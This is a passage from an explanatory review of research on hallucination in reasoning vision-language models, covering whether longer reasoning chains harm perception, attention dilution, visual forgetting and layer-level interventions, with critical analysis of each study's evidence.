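| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, existence | GPT-5 | 97.1% | 57.7% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, medical | GPT-5 | 60.8% | 31.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, industry | GPT-5 | 72.6% | 85.1% |
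| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, fashion | GPT-5 | 67.8% | 44.3% |

GPT-5 counted no better than its predecessors in altered images, and 84.5 per cent of its answers were the familiar number. Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3-VL models scored between 13 and 20 per cent on the same images. But GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images than on the originals, so editing an image doesn't make it harder unless the model has a strong expectation about the detail that changed.

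## Does longer reasoning produce more hallucination?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that longer reasoning chains increase hallucination. In their account, models trained to reason at length do better at mathematics but worse at describing what an image shows. One might expect longer reasoning to reduce hallucination, because a model that reasons step by step about an image has more chances to notice a mistake than one that answers at once.

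The claim that longer reasoning produces more hallucination can mean two things. The weaker claim is that a longer chain contains more false statements, which is almost certainly true because it contains more statements. If each statement about the image independently has a 2 per cent chance of being false, a chain of ten statements has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a chain of fifty has a 64 per cent chance. This would hold even if length had no effect on how well the model perceives the image, and the final answer might still be right. The stronger claim is that writing a long chain makes the model worse at answering questions about the image. Most of the evidence concerns answers, so it bears on the stronger claim.

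### Reasoning models and their base models

Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models from 2025, all built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 or 7 billion parameters. They compared each with the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size on five benchmarks that mostly test perception (MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHAL). All the reasoning models did worse than their base models. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

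The kind of training also mattered. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained with reinforcement learning alone, then models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on worked solutions teaches a model to imitate their form, including steps that the question doesn't need. In their example, OpenVLThinker, which had both kinds of training, wrote a long chain of reasoning about a picture of a shoe and wrongly inferred that the shoe was already tied. Ocean-R1, trained with reinforcement learning alone, wrote a shorter chain and avoided the mistake.

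Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found the same pattern on AMBER, a benchmark that covers objects, attributes and relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than two reasoning models built on it, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision. MM-Eureka, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, answered 83.3 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly. R1-Onevision, which was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, answered 81.5 per cent correctly. Liu and colleagues had already studied both reasoning models, so the AMBER result extends the finding to another benchmark but not to another family of models.

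A reasoning model also differs from its base model in training data, not just in the length of its reasoning chains. For MM-Eureka, Liu and colleagues list about 15,000 reasoning examples in the training data and no perception examples. Training on mathematics could weaken a model's ability to interpret photographs even if it still gave one-word answers. Comparing finished models can't separate such an effect from an effect of length. Liu and colleagues did no retraining of their own, and they describe their conclusions about training data as only observational.

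There is also evidence that reasoning training can improve perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested how well models read geometry diagrams before and after such training. Every method except supervised fine-tuning on examples with images improved their reading, including fine-tuning on text alone. After text-only fine-tuning, the models reflected on earlier steps more often for diagrams they had previously misread but now read correctly than for diagrams they had read correctly all along, which suggests that some of the gain came from catching mistakes.

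Fine-tuning with images performs poorly in both sets of results, but the results for reinforcement learning differ. This is probably because reinforcement learning on geometry problems rewards a model for reading diagrams correctly, but not for interpreting photographs better.

### Varying the length within one model

An experiment that changes only the length of the chain avoids the problem of training data. Liu and colleagues used three methods:

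- They set a token budget, which limits how much the model can write before it answers.
- They interrupted the model partway through its reasoning and appended the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue.
- They steered the model's hidden states, the vectors that it computes at each layer for each token.

For steering, they sorted the chains that a model had already written into long and short ones. They averaged the hidden states in each group, layer by layer, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a small multiple of the difference while the model wrote a new chain:

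direction = average state in long chains − average state in short chains

steered state = original state + α × direction

The multiplier α ran from −0.15 to 0.15, and higher values produced longer chains.

Liu and colleagues applied these methods to five reasoning models on six benchmarks. Accuracy generally rose with reasoning length and then fell, but the best length depended on the task. Longer chains worked better on MathVista, a collection of mathematical problems with images, while accuracy on MMHAL, which asks open questions about photographs, peaked at short or moderate lengths. The chains in the steering experiment were quite short, at most 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception.

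*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found a similar curve with a different method. Reasoning models had to answer at successive points in their own chains, from no reasoning to the complete chain. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then began to fall, and the paper considers perception errors a likely cause of the decline.

These curves are better evidence than the comparison with base models, because the weights and training data stay the same. The steering result may still be confounded by question difficulty, because the long and short chains came from different questions and models presumably write more when a question is hard. The steering direction may therefore contain whatever the model computes on hard questions, along with a tendency to write more. Adding it could lower accuracy even if length itself were harmless.

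*PVFH-Bench* (2026) includes questions with a false premise, about an object that could plausibly be in the picture but isn't. Models produced longer reasoning chains on these questions and answered them less accurately. If researchers simply sorted answers by length, such cases would make long reasoning look harmful, even though the false premise had caused both the length and the error.

Fang and colleagues tried a gentler intervention, deleting the least informative 10 per cent of tokens from the chains of five reasoning models and training each model on its own shortened chains. Hallucination fell in 13 of 15 comparisons across three measures, mostly by small amounts. R1-Onevision got worse on one measure, as the share of its captions containing an invented object rose from 36.7 to 40.0 per cent, or ten more captions out of 300. The deleted tokens were mainly function words and transitions,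 so the chains kept nearly all of their content. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of padding than about how many steps a model should take.

### The empty chain

Liu and colleagues tested whether removing reasoning helps perception by keeping the format of a reasoning chain but leaving it empty. Accuracy fell well below its level at normal reasoning lengths on both the reasoning and the perception benchmarks, which suggests that reasoning does not simply damage perception.

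That seems to show that even perception needs some reasoning, but a model that always wrote a reasoning chain in training has probably never had to answer after an empty one. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared empty thoughts with thinking switched off, using open models that allow both. With an empty thought, Qwen3.8-27B, the Gemma 4 models and DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video than with thinking off. Neither condition contains any reasoning, so the difference must come from the prompt format. The empty-chain result of Liu and colleagues probably includes a similar loss of accuracy.

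A similar problem affects very small token budgets. Lin and colleagues let each model write one thought of up to 2,048 tokens, cut it at various points and read off the answer at each one. When they cut at 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma scored more than 13 points lower than it did without thinking. A thought cut that early may stop halfway through describing the picture. Some of the rise in the rise-and-fall curves could therefore be scores recovering from the effect of cutting the thought too early.

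### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

Models do best on mathematics and perception at different reasoning lengths, so a test at one fixed length can overstate or understate a model's ability. Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench to measure both reasoning and perception across lengths. It has 1,000 questions from existing benchmarks, 500 on reasoning and 500 on perception. GPT-4o marks the open-ended answers. It scores perception answers from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

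Their summary score, RH-AUC, is the area under a curve. For each length, the researchers record the model's accuracy on reasoning (*R*) and on perception (*H*, where a higher value means less hallucination). They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, put the points in order of *R* and add up the areas between neighbouring points:

RH-AUC = sum of (next *R* − this *R*) × (this *H* + next *H*) ÷ 2

Here is an invented model at three lengths, rescaled by its own lowest and highest scores:

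| Chain length | Reasoning accuracy | Perception accuracy | *R* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 48% | 62% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Long | 50% | 52% | 1 | 0 |

The area is 0.8 × (0.8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.72 for the first pair of points and 0.2 × (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.10 for the second, for a total of 0.82. The score is high because most of the model's improvement in reasoning comes before its perception starts to decline.

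The real models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The token counts in this selection are averages for the perception questions.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 122 | 43.8% | 0.46 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
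| OpenVLThinker-7B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 0.55 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models balance the two abilities better, and that reinforcement learning alone gives a better balance than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also find that the amount of training data matters less than its type. For example, R1-OneVision was trained on more than 150,000 examples but shares the lowest score.

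RH-AUC is a poor guide to which model to use. ThinkLite beats OpenVLThinker on both perception and reasoning but has a lower RH-AUC, and R1-OneVision beats LLM-R1 on both but has the same RH-AUC. This is expected if the rescaling uses each model's own range, as in the invented example, because such rescaling removes both the absolute level of accuracy and the size of any decline. If the invented model's perception scores had been 61.8, 62 and 61 per cent, its RH-AUC would still be 0.82, although long chains would have lowered its perception score by one point instead of ten.

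With that rescaling, a model scores 0.5 if its perception falls linearly as its reasoning improves, but also if both improve together linearly. Only the first case involves the trade-off that the metric is supposed to detect, so a score near 0.5, which most of the models have, gives very little evidence of whether a model has that trade-off.

The plain accuracies are more useful. The two 7-billion-parameter models that were fine-tuned first wrote the longest chains on perception questions and were the least accurate of their size. This fits the claim that longer reasoning produces more hallucination, but the fine-tuning could explain it equally well.

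### Results from newer and larger models

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models built on Qwen2.5-VL, and this limitation turns out to matter. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) asked 13 open models the same questions twice, once for a direct answer and once with an instruction to think step by step. The models had ordinary instruction training and their weights did not change between runs, so training data can't explain differences between the two sets of answers.

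On RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, 12 of the 13 models did worse when they reasoned. On HallusionBench, the test with edited images, 9 of the 13 did better. Six of them show the range:

| Model | RealWorldQA, direct | RealWorldQA, step by step | HallusionBench, direct | HallusionBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2% | 65.9% | 72.0% | 69.6% |
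| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.7% | 67.6% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.5% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.3% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 66.0% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 73.3% | 64.4% | 68.6% | 66.9% |

Sammani and colleagues conclude that concise answers do better on both perception and hallucination benchmarks. Their RealWorldQA results support this, but their HallusionBench results mostly don't. All four Qwen3-VL models improved on HallusionBench, while two of the three Qwen2.5-VL models got worse. The harm that Liu and colleagues found may be partly due to a weakness in the one model family they studied.

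Sammani and colleagues also tested length directly, by stopping the chains of six Qwen models at 300 tokens instead of 1,024. With the plain step-by-step instruction, this changed RealWorldQA scores by between −0.8 and +2.2 points. On WeMath, a set of mathematical problems, the same limit lowered one model's score by 11.3 points. Reasoning had lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's RealWorldQA score by 4.3 points, and the shorter limit recovered only 0.1. Either the damage happened within the first 300 tokens or most of these chains were never longer than that, so very long chains did not cause the drop.

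When Sammani and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B revise its own chain over several rounds, its RealWorldQA score dropped from 69.7 to 49.7 per cent, and the 300-token limit recovered about half of the loss. But when they sampled several separate chains and took the most common answer, 6 of the 13 models beat their direct answers. Voting removes errors that differ from chain to chain, but it wouldn't help if reasoning always led a model to the same familiar but wrong answer, so at least some of the harm in those six models is closer to random slips.

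The effect is even weaker in GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the tests. The first three rows of the table are perception tests, and all but RealWorldQA come from the MMStar benchmark.

| Test | Direct | Step by step | Structured steps | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 73.6% | 73.6% | 77.8% | 71.9% |
| Coarse perception | 76.3% | 73.5% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Fine-grained perception | 58.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% | 58.1% |
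| Mathematics | 52.2% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 82.5% |

Prompting GPT-5.2 to break the question down, organise the information, reason and summarise improved all three perception scores, but self-revision lowered them all. Both methods make the model write more than it would in a direct answer, so length alone can't explain the changes in scores.

*PerceptionComp* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, answered questions about videos more accurately when it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy rose consistently as the token limit for reasoning increased from 1,024 to 8,192. These questions require several observations in sequence, such as identifying a person, finding the right moment and then checking a relation. A written chain of reasoning helps the model keep track of what it has found. When a question needs only one look, a chain adds little useful information and creates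 many opportunities for error. Whether a question needs one observation or several explains the conflicting results better than the length of the reasoning alone.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 open models with a thinking mode, some of them from 2026. Thinking for up to 2,048 tokens made all 13 more accurate on average across 40 image tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.8 per cent without thinking and above 69.7 per cent with about 400 tokens per question. But only 3 of the 40 tasks test basic perception. The others include judging memes, reading charts and choosing moves in games, so the average could rise even if models got worse at simple questions about what is in a picture.

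On some visual tasks, thinking made almost no difference. When models counted how many times an action was repeated in a video, the best accuracy was 28.6 per cent without thinking and 30.2 per cent with it. On yes-or-no questions about whether objects would touch or vehicles would collide, guessing would score 50 per cent, and no model that could think exceeded 58 per cent at any thinking budget.

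### More accurate and more confident

Lin and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. They evaluated these probabilities with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Thinking worsened the Brier score on images for 10 of the 13 models, although all 13 became more accurate.

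A model's Brier score can worsen even as its accuracy improves, if the model becomes much surer of its mistakes. Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions, gets six right, and always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.7. Its Brier score is 0.50. If it reasons first, gets seven right and always gives its choice 0.98, the score rises to 0.58, which is worse. The model makes fewer errors, but its confidence now implies an error rate of 2% when the actual rate is 30%.

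Part of this effect comes from the method. Once a chain has stated its conclusion, the matching option will get a probability close to 1, even if the earlier steps were doubtful. Averaging the probabilities over several chains would show how often the model reaches a different conclusion, but Lin and colleagues sampled only one chain per question.

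## Why does the image lose influence as the reasoning grows?

Researchers who find that reasoning models misread images often blame attention. A reasoning chain grows with every token while the number of visual tokens stays fixed, so the image gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. Other researchers trace the problem to particular moments in the chain or layers of the network. Others disagree, arguing that models take in the image well enough but fail to combine it with the text.

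Most of the evidence comes from open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters released in 2024 and 2025. Outsiders can't read the attention weights of commercial models, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the leading models of 2026.

### The arithmetic of dilution

The attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer are called heads. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, measure the image's share by adding up the weights on all the visual tokens and averaging over the heads:

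visual attention share at step *t* = (1 ÷ *H*) × sum of *A*(*h*, *t*, *j*) over all heads *h* and all visual tokens *j*

*H* is the number of heads, and *A*(*h*, *t*, *j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j* while the model generates token *t*. Chen and colleagues calculate the share for the last layer, while others calculate it for every layer.

Suppose an image has 1,000 visual tokens, the question has 100 tokens, and every text token gets five times the weight of a visual token. The shares then depend only on how much the model has written:

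| Length of chain | Image | Question | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 300 tokens | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 1,900 tokens | 9% | 5% | 86% |

The image's share falls from 67 to 9 per cent even though the model treats each visual token exactly as it did at the start.

This dilution happens if nothing else changes, but a real model could in principle counteract it whenever it needed a detail from the image, because softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. If a clock covers 10 of the visual tokens and the model gives each of them 1,000 times its usual weight, the image's share after 1,900 tokens rises from 9 to 52 per cent. This requires raising their scores by only 6.9, since *e* to the power of 6.9 is about 1,000.

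### Attention in reasoning models

Liu and colleagues compared attention in a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, layer by layer. The reasoning model gave less attention to visual tokens, especially in the deeper layers, and more to instruction tokens. When the researchers steered it into writing longer reasoning chains, its attention moved further from the image and towards the end of the instruction. Using 300 photographs from MSCOCO, Fang and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave much less attention to visual tokens than Qwen2.5-VL did.

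Dilution alone can't explain what Liu and colleagues found. Like the image, the instruction has a fixed number of tokens, so a longer chain should dilute both equally, as it does in the table. If the instruction gains attention while the image loses it, the model must be scoring the two differently. Reasoning training could cause this, since many of its problems depend on the question's exact wording.

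The remedy that Fang and colleagues based on their diagnosis doesn't give much support to the dilution explanation either. They trained models on reasoning chains with the least informative 10 per cent of tokens removed, and reported less hallucination. In the example above, shortening the 1,900-token chain by a tenth would raise the image's share only from 9.1 to 10.0 per cent. Such a small change is unlikely to explain the improvement, which may result more from training on tidier text.

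Chen and colleagues measured how attention to the image declines within a reasoning chain. They took the average share of attention on the image in a window at the start and subtracted the average in an equally long window at the end. The decline was smaller in correct responses than in incorrect ones. But question difficulty could again explain this, since harder questions tend to produce both longer chains and more errors.

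### What attention weights leave out

Attention is only a rough guide to influence, partly because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. If the visual tokens get 4 per cent of the attention weight but their value vectors are 50 times as large as the text's, they can contribute about twice as much as all the text together. The text tokens may also carry information from the image, because the model attended to the image when computing their hidden states. A model that attends to the word "clock" in its own reasoning may therefore be using the image indirectly.

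*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this caution. The researchers gave three open models a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts as text, speech and diagrams, then trained a simple classifier to pick out the useful facts based on the attention each received. The classifier was only moderately accurate, although the models could identify the facts themselves almost perfectly when asked. A similar classifier used attention patterns to identify without error whether a fact came from text, speech or a diagram, so attention evidently shows where information came from much better than whether the model needed it.

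### Removing the image partway through

Removing the image avoids the problem of interpreting attention weights. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, did this with QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They let it write a normal reasoning chain for each question and divided the chain into eight equal parts. They then gave the model the first part, the first two parts, and so on, each time having it finish the problem without the image. To remove any visual information stored in the states of the text tokens, they also cleared the stored keys and values, so the model had to reread the earlier part of the chain as plain text.

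Sun and colleagues tested the model on MathVista questions, excluding the 30.9 per cent it could answer from the question alone. On the rest, the model scored 43.1 per cent with the image present throughout and 40.9 per cent when they removed the image halfway through the reasoning. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points. Similarly, the image faded from the attention maps after roughly the first fifth of the reasoning chain.

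Sun and colleagues call this *visual forgetting* and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half. The experiment shows that the model relies on its text, but not that it relies on it too much. The text may already contain the information the model needs from the image, just as someone who has copied every length and angle from a geometry diagram can finish the problem without the diagram. The text may also contain a provisional answer by the midpoint, in which case removing the image would have little effect. To show harmful forgetting, the researchers would need questions that the model gets wrong because it didn't use the image again.

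Their remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning, comes closer to testing this. It inserts a compressed copy of the image partway through the chain, with a prompt such as "Let me see the image again". The resulting models beat the previous best average on five mathematical benchmarks by 3.4 points. However, that result compares whole systems that differ in more than the second copy of the image, because Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on around 200,000 long chains generated by QVQ. Only a comparison between models with the same training, with and without the second copy, could isolate its effect.

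Chen and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to reward a model for keeping up its attention. One of their rewards is

memory reward = 1 + (visual share at the end − visual share at the start)

A model can increase this reward by attending more to the image at the end or less at the start. Two further rewards encourage it to name things in the image late in the chain and to attend to the regions that matter for the question. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.8 per cent on MathVista, compared with 62.3 for its base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its score on RealWorldQA, a perception test, barely changed (69.7 against 69.3). This is strange, since the method is meant to keep the model attending to the image. The result looks better beside that of VLAA-Thinking-7B, another reasoning model, which scored 68.0 on MathVista but only 65.4 on RealWorldQA. Rewarding attention may have prevented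 the loss of perception that often comes with reasoning training, though the two models also differ in their training data.

### Uncertain transitions

If dilution were the whole story, errors should become steadily more common along the chain. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, argue that they cluster at transitions, where the model writes words such as "however", "therefore" or "wait". They identify uncertain steps by their entropy:

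entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over every possible next token

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more tokens. Qian and colleagues set the threshold for high entropy at 1.0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, below the threshold, and three give 1.10, above it.

In reasoning chains for 700 questions from RealWorldQA and 1,000 from MathVista, more than 70 per cent of transition words had high entropy, and over 70 per cent of errors came right after such points. The error rate around transitions was three times the rate in ordinary description. Attention to the image was also low there, and the model rarely recovered. It reconsidered on its own in only 4 of 63 cases, and prompting it to reflect produced a correction in 8 of 72. Even when it wrote a phrase like "Let me check", its attention to the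 image did not rise.

The last finding is the most informative, because a model that was really checking the image should attend to it. The low attention at transitions is less surprising, because whether "however" or "therefore" comes next depends mainly on the argument so far. Even in a flawless chain of reasoning, a model would need little information from the image to choose that word.

Qian and colleagues also compared hallucinated words with words that the image supports. In layers 11 to 20, attention to the image was greater for the supported words and more concentrated on particular regions. They infer that these layers fail to tie the hallucinated words to visual evidence. But an invented object has no region to attend to, so when a model writes "sea" about a picture without any sea, its attention would be scattered whatever caused the mistake.

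The V-STAR training method rewards Qwen2.5-VL-7B for attending to the image in layers 11 to 20 at high-entropy steps, and gives a smaller bonus for attending to it throughout the reasoning chain. During training, it also inserts prompts to reflect into the chains. It then deletes these prompts from the chains that end in correct answers and fine-tunes the model on those chains, so that the model learns to reflect without being prompted.

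| Training | RealWorldQA | Hallucination score (MMHAL, higher is better) | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 68.8 | 3.50 | 59.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 69.7 | 3.81 | 62.4 |
| Attention reward, no forced reflection | 71.7 | 3.92 | 67.3 |
| Forced reflection, no attention reward | 71.6 | 3.99 | 67.0 |
| Both | 72.6 | 4.12 | 68.9 |

Adding the attention reward to a reward for correct answers clearly improves results, most of all in geometry. This suggests that attention to the image has some causal role. It doesn't show that transitions are the critical moments, since the method also rewards attention elsewhere. A better test would give the same reward at randomly chosen steps and check whether the model improved less. Forced reflection works about as well as the attention reward, but their effects are hard to separate because the reward for reflecting also depends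 on attention to the image.

### Associative steps

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, accept that attention to the image declines. But they point out that it also declines in models that don't write reasoning chains, so they looked for a cause specific to reasoning. They used GPT-5 to divide R1-Onevision-7B's chains into normal steps and associative ones, which they call *divergent thinking*, and three annotators checked the labels. The associative steps contained about five times as much hallucination as the normal ones.

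This ratio partly depends on what counts as associative. If a model is given a picture of a man in a suit and describes the office he is going to, the description is an association, but it also adds something the picture doesn't show. If annotators identify divergent thinking by how it departs from the picture, the reasoning they label divergent will contain more hallucination almost by definition.

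Ma and colleagues also found that, of the final answer's attention to the image and the chain, less than 4 per cent went to the image. They think this is how errors in the chain reach the answer. But an answer that sums up a sound chain would also attend mostly to the chain.

To find divergent steps automatically, they use a measure called *visual entropy*. They take the final hidden state of each visual token and calculate how likely it would be to produce a given word. If the word is "cat" and the image contains a cat, a few visual tokens should favour it strongly. If it has no particular place in the image, any support for it will be spread out. For *m* visual tokens,

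visual entropy of a word = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* ÷ log *m*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that visual token *i* gives to the word. This measures spread only if the *pᵢ* are first rescaled to add up to one across the image, a step missing from the definition. Without it, a word that no part of the image suggests would get a score close to zero, the same as a well-supported one.

When the word the model is about to write has a visual entropy above 0.5, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate word by *e* to the power of −0.75 × that candidate's visual entropy. Suppose there are four visual tokens, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The support for "dog" is spread evenly over the four tokens, so its visual entropy is 1. One token has 97 per cent of the support for "cat", so the visual entropy of "cat" is 0.12. The adjusted values are 0.24 for "dog" and 0.27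 for "cat", so the model writes "cat". The adjustment can at most roughly halve one word's probability relative to another's, so it only changes choices that were fairly close.

With PixelReasoner-7B, this lowered the share of descriptions containing an invented object from 22.0 to 15.4 per cent. Applying it only to normal steps had almost no effect (21.8 per cent), but this is weak evidence that divergent steps cause the inventions, because the result was almost guaranteed. The method defines normal steps as those where the chosen word already has low visual entropy, so penalising words with high visual entropy will rarely change the choice there. The experiment shows that visual entropy can be used to find and remove many invented objects, but it gives no independent evidence that association causes them.

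Ma and colleagues also tried PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, at the same divergent steps. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell only to 19.6 per cent. Weak attention may therefore explain some of the hallucination at these steps, but how well the image supported each word was a better guide to what the model should avoid.

### Perception layers and reasoning layers

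Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, draw on earlier studies of attention to describe early layers as mostly collecting visual evidence and deeper layers as mostly reasoning over text. On this account, hallucination can begin in two ways. In *perceptual bias*, attention in the early layers is too scattered to pick up the relevant evidence. In *reasoning drift*, the deeper layers lose track of earlier steps and reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

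Lu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations by hand. They attributed about 16 per cent to perceptual bias and 20 per cent to reasoning drift, and found both together in about 10 per cent. These two causes leave about 54 per cent of the sample unexplained if the last group is separate from the other two, or 74 per cent if it is included in them.

Their intervention needs no training. It picks out early heads that give at least 22 per cent of their attention to the image, and later heads that give it at most 1 per cent. It then multiplies the output of the first group by 1.16 and of the second by 1.30. Across three reasoning models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 points. The separate effects of the two groups on HallusionBench, the test with edited images, are more revealing:

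| Model | Unchanged | Image heads amplified | Text heads amplified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 64.8% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 49.4% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| R1-Onevision-7B | 58.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 60.8% |

Strengthening the heads that attend almost entirely to text helped all three models, though it should have made them worse if they failed because text had crowded out the image. Ocean-R1 gained 5 points from this change and lost about 1 when its image heads were strengthened instead. These results support Lu and colleagues' claim that neglect of the image is not the only cause of the failures. But on MathVista, Kimi-VL gained almost the same amount from strengthening either group (5.7 and 5.9 points) and hardly any more from strengthening both, so strengthening heads may help somewhat whatever their role. Strengthening randomly chosen heads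 would be a useful control for this.

It is also uncertain which layers are involved. Lu and colleagues looked for image heads in the first seven layers and text heads from the third layer onwards, so their two stages overlap. They chose these limits after trying more than 150 configurations, partly on the benchmarks they report, which may have inflated the gains. Qian and colleagues place the decisive failure in layers 11 to 20 of a model from the same family as Ocean-R1 and R1-Onevision. Both groups could be right if evidence from the image passes through several stages, but a developer can't tell from either result which layers to fix.

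### Recognising facts without combining them

Wang and colleagues argue that perception is not the main obstacle. They tested four small open models that accept text, images and speech on puzzles such as "Bob is curious, and curious people are purple. What colour is Bob?" The rule was always written, but the fact about Bob could be a written sentence, a recording or a simple diagram. Each condition had 1,000 puzzles with four possible answers.

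Some puzzles required combining three facts. The models averaged 94.6 per cent when all three were in text, 82.4 when they were in speech and 73.2 when they were in diagrams. When each fact came in a different form, the average fell to 52.0 per cent. Trouble with diagrams alone does not explain this drop, since replacing two of the three diagrams with text and speech should have made the puzzles easier. The drop varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 87.5 per cent with diagrams alone to 49.9 with mixed facts, while Phi-4 Multimodal fell only from 80.0 to 79.1.

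On simpler puzzles with one decisive fact, Wang and colleagues asked the models to list all the facts in one prompt and reason about them in a second. This greatly improved accuracy in the three models they tried. It also made the models write more text before answering, which should have lowered accuracy if dilution were the main problem. Listing the facts seems to help because it turns visual information into text, the form in which these models reason best. This may also be why removing the image halfway through QVQ's chains did little harm, since the model had probably written down most of what it needed by then.

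In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues also made attention more even in the first four layers by raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into weights. This improved accuracy, but the same change in middle or late layers had little effect. The experiment changes attention directly, so it is better evidence of cause than any comparison of attention in right and wrong answers. It supports the view that the problem lies in how the early layers weigh the model's sources, rather than in a gradual loss of the image over a long chain of reasoning.

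The puzzles leave out much of what makes real images difficult. Each diagram shows a fact as labelled words joined by an arrow, so recognising it is much like reading text. A model that can't count the legs of a dog in a photograph would write the wrong number in its list, then reason from that number in the second prompt.

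## Do errors in the written reasoning cause the errors in the answer?

A model that miscounts a dog's legs in its reasoning chain will usually give the same wrong number as its answer. The miscount may have caused the wrong answer, or the model may have computed its answer before writing the chain, in which case correcting the chain would not change the answer. The difference matters to developers who hope to fix answers by correcting chains, and to anyone who reads a chain to decide whether to trust the answer.

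### Errors that occur together

Fang and colleagues used CHAIR, which counts invented objects, to separately score the reasoning chains and the answers of two reasoning models from 2025, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision. When a chain contained an invented object, the answer usually did too, and at a higher rate than the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, their non-reasoning base model. Answers almost never contained invented objects when the chain had none.

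Ma and colleagues asked R1-Onevision-7B to describe images in detail and compared the rate of hallucination in each reasoning chain with the rate in its answer. The correlation was above 0.96. They also report an R² above 0.92, but for two variables R² is the square of the correlation, so it adds no evidence.

Both groups conclude that hallucinations spread from the chain to the answer. Neither result shows this, because a difficult image could cause hallucinations in both the chain and the answer. Suppose half the images in a test are so cluttered that the model invents an object 90 per cent of the time in the chain and 90 per cent of the time in the answer. The other half are simple, and both rates are 2 per cent. Even if the chain had no influence on the answer, the answer would contain an invented object 88 per cent of the time after a hallucinated chain and 10 per cent of the time after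 a clean one.

The task probably also raised the correlation, because a model that reasons about how to describe a picture and then describes it writes more or less the same text twice.

An individual chain can suggest that an error in the reasoning caused the error in the answer, but it doesn't prove it. *PVFH-Bench*, the benchmark of questions with false premises, includes a chain in which the model tentatively describes something as "a newspaper or a large magazine". Later steps treat it as the object in the question, which isn't in the picture, and the answer assumes the object is there. A model that had assumed from the start that the object was present could have written the same chain.

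### Planted errors

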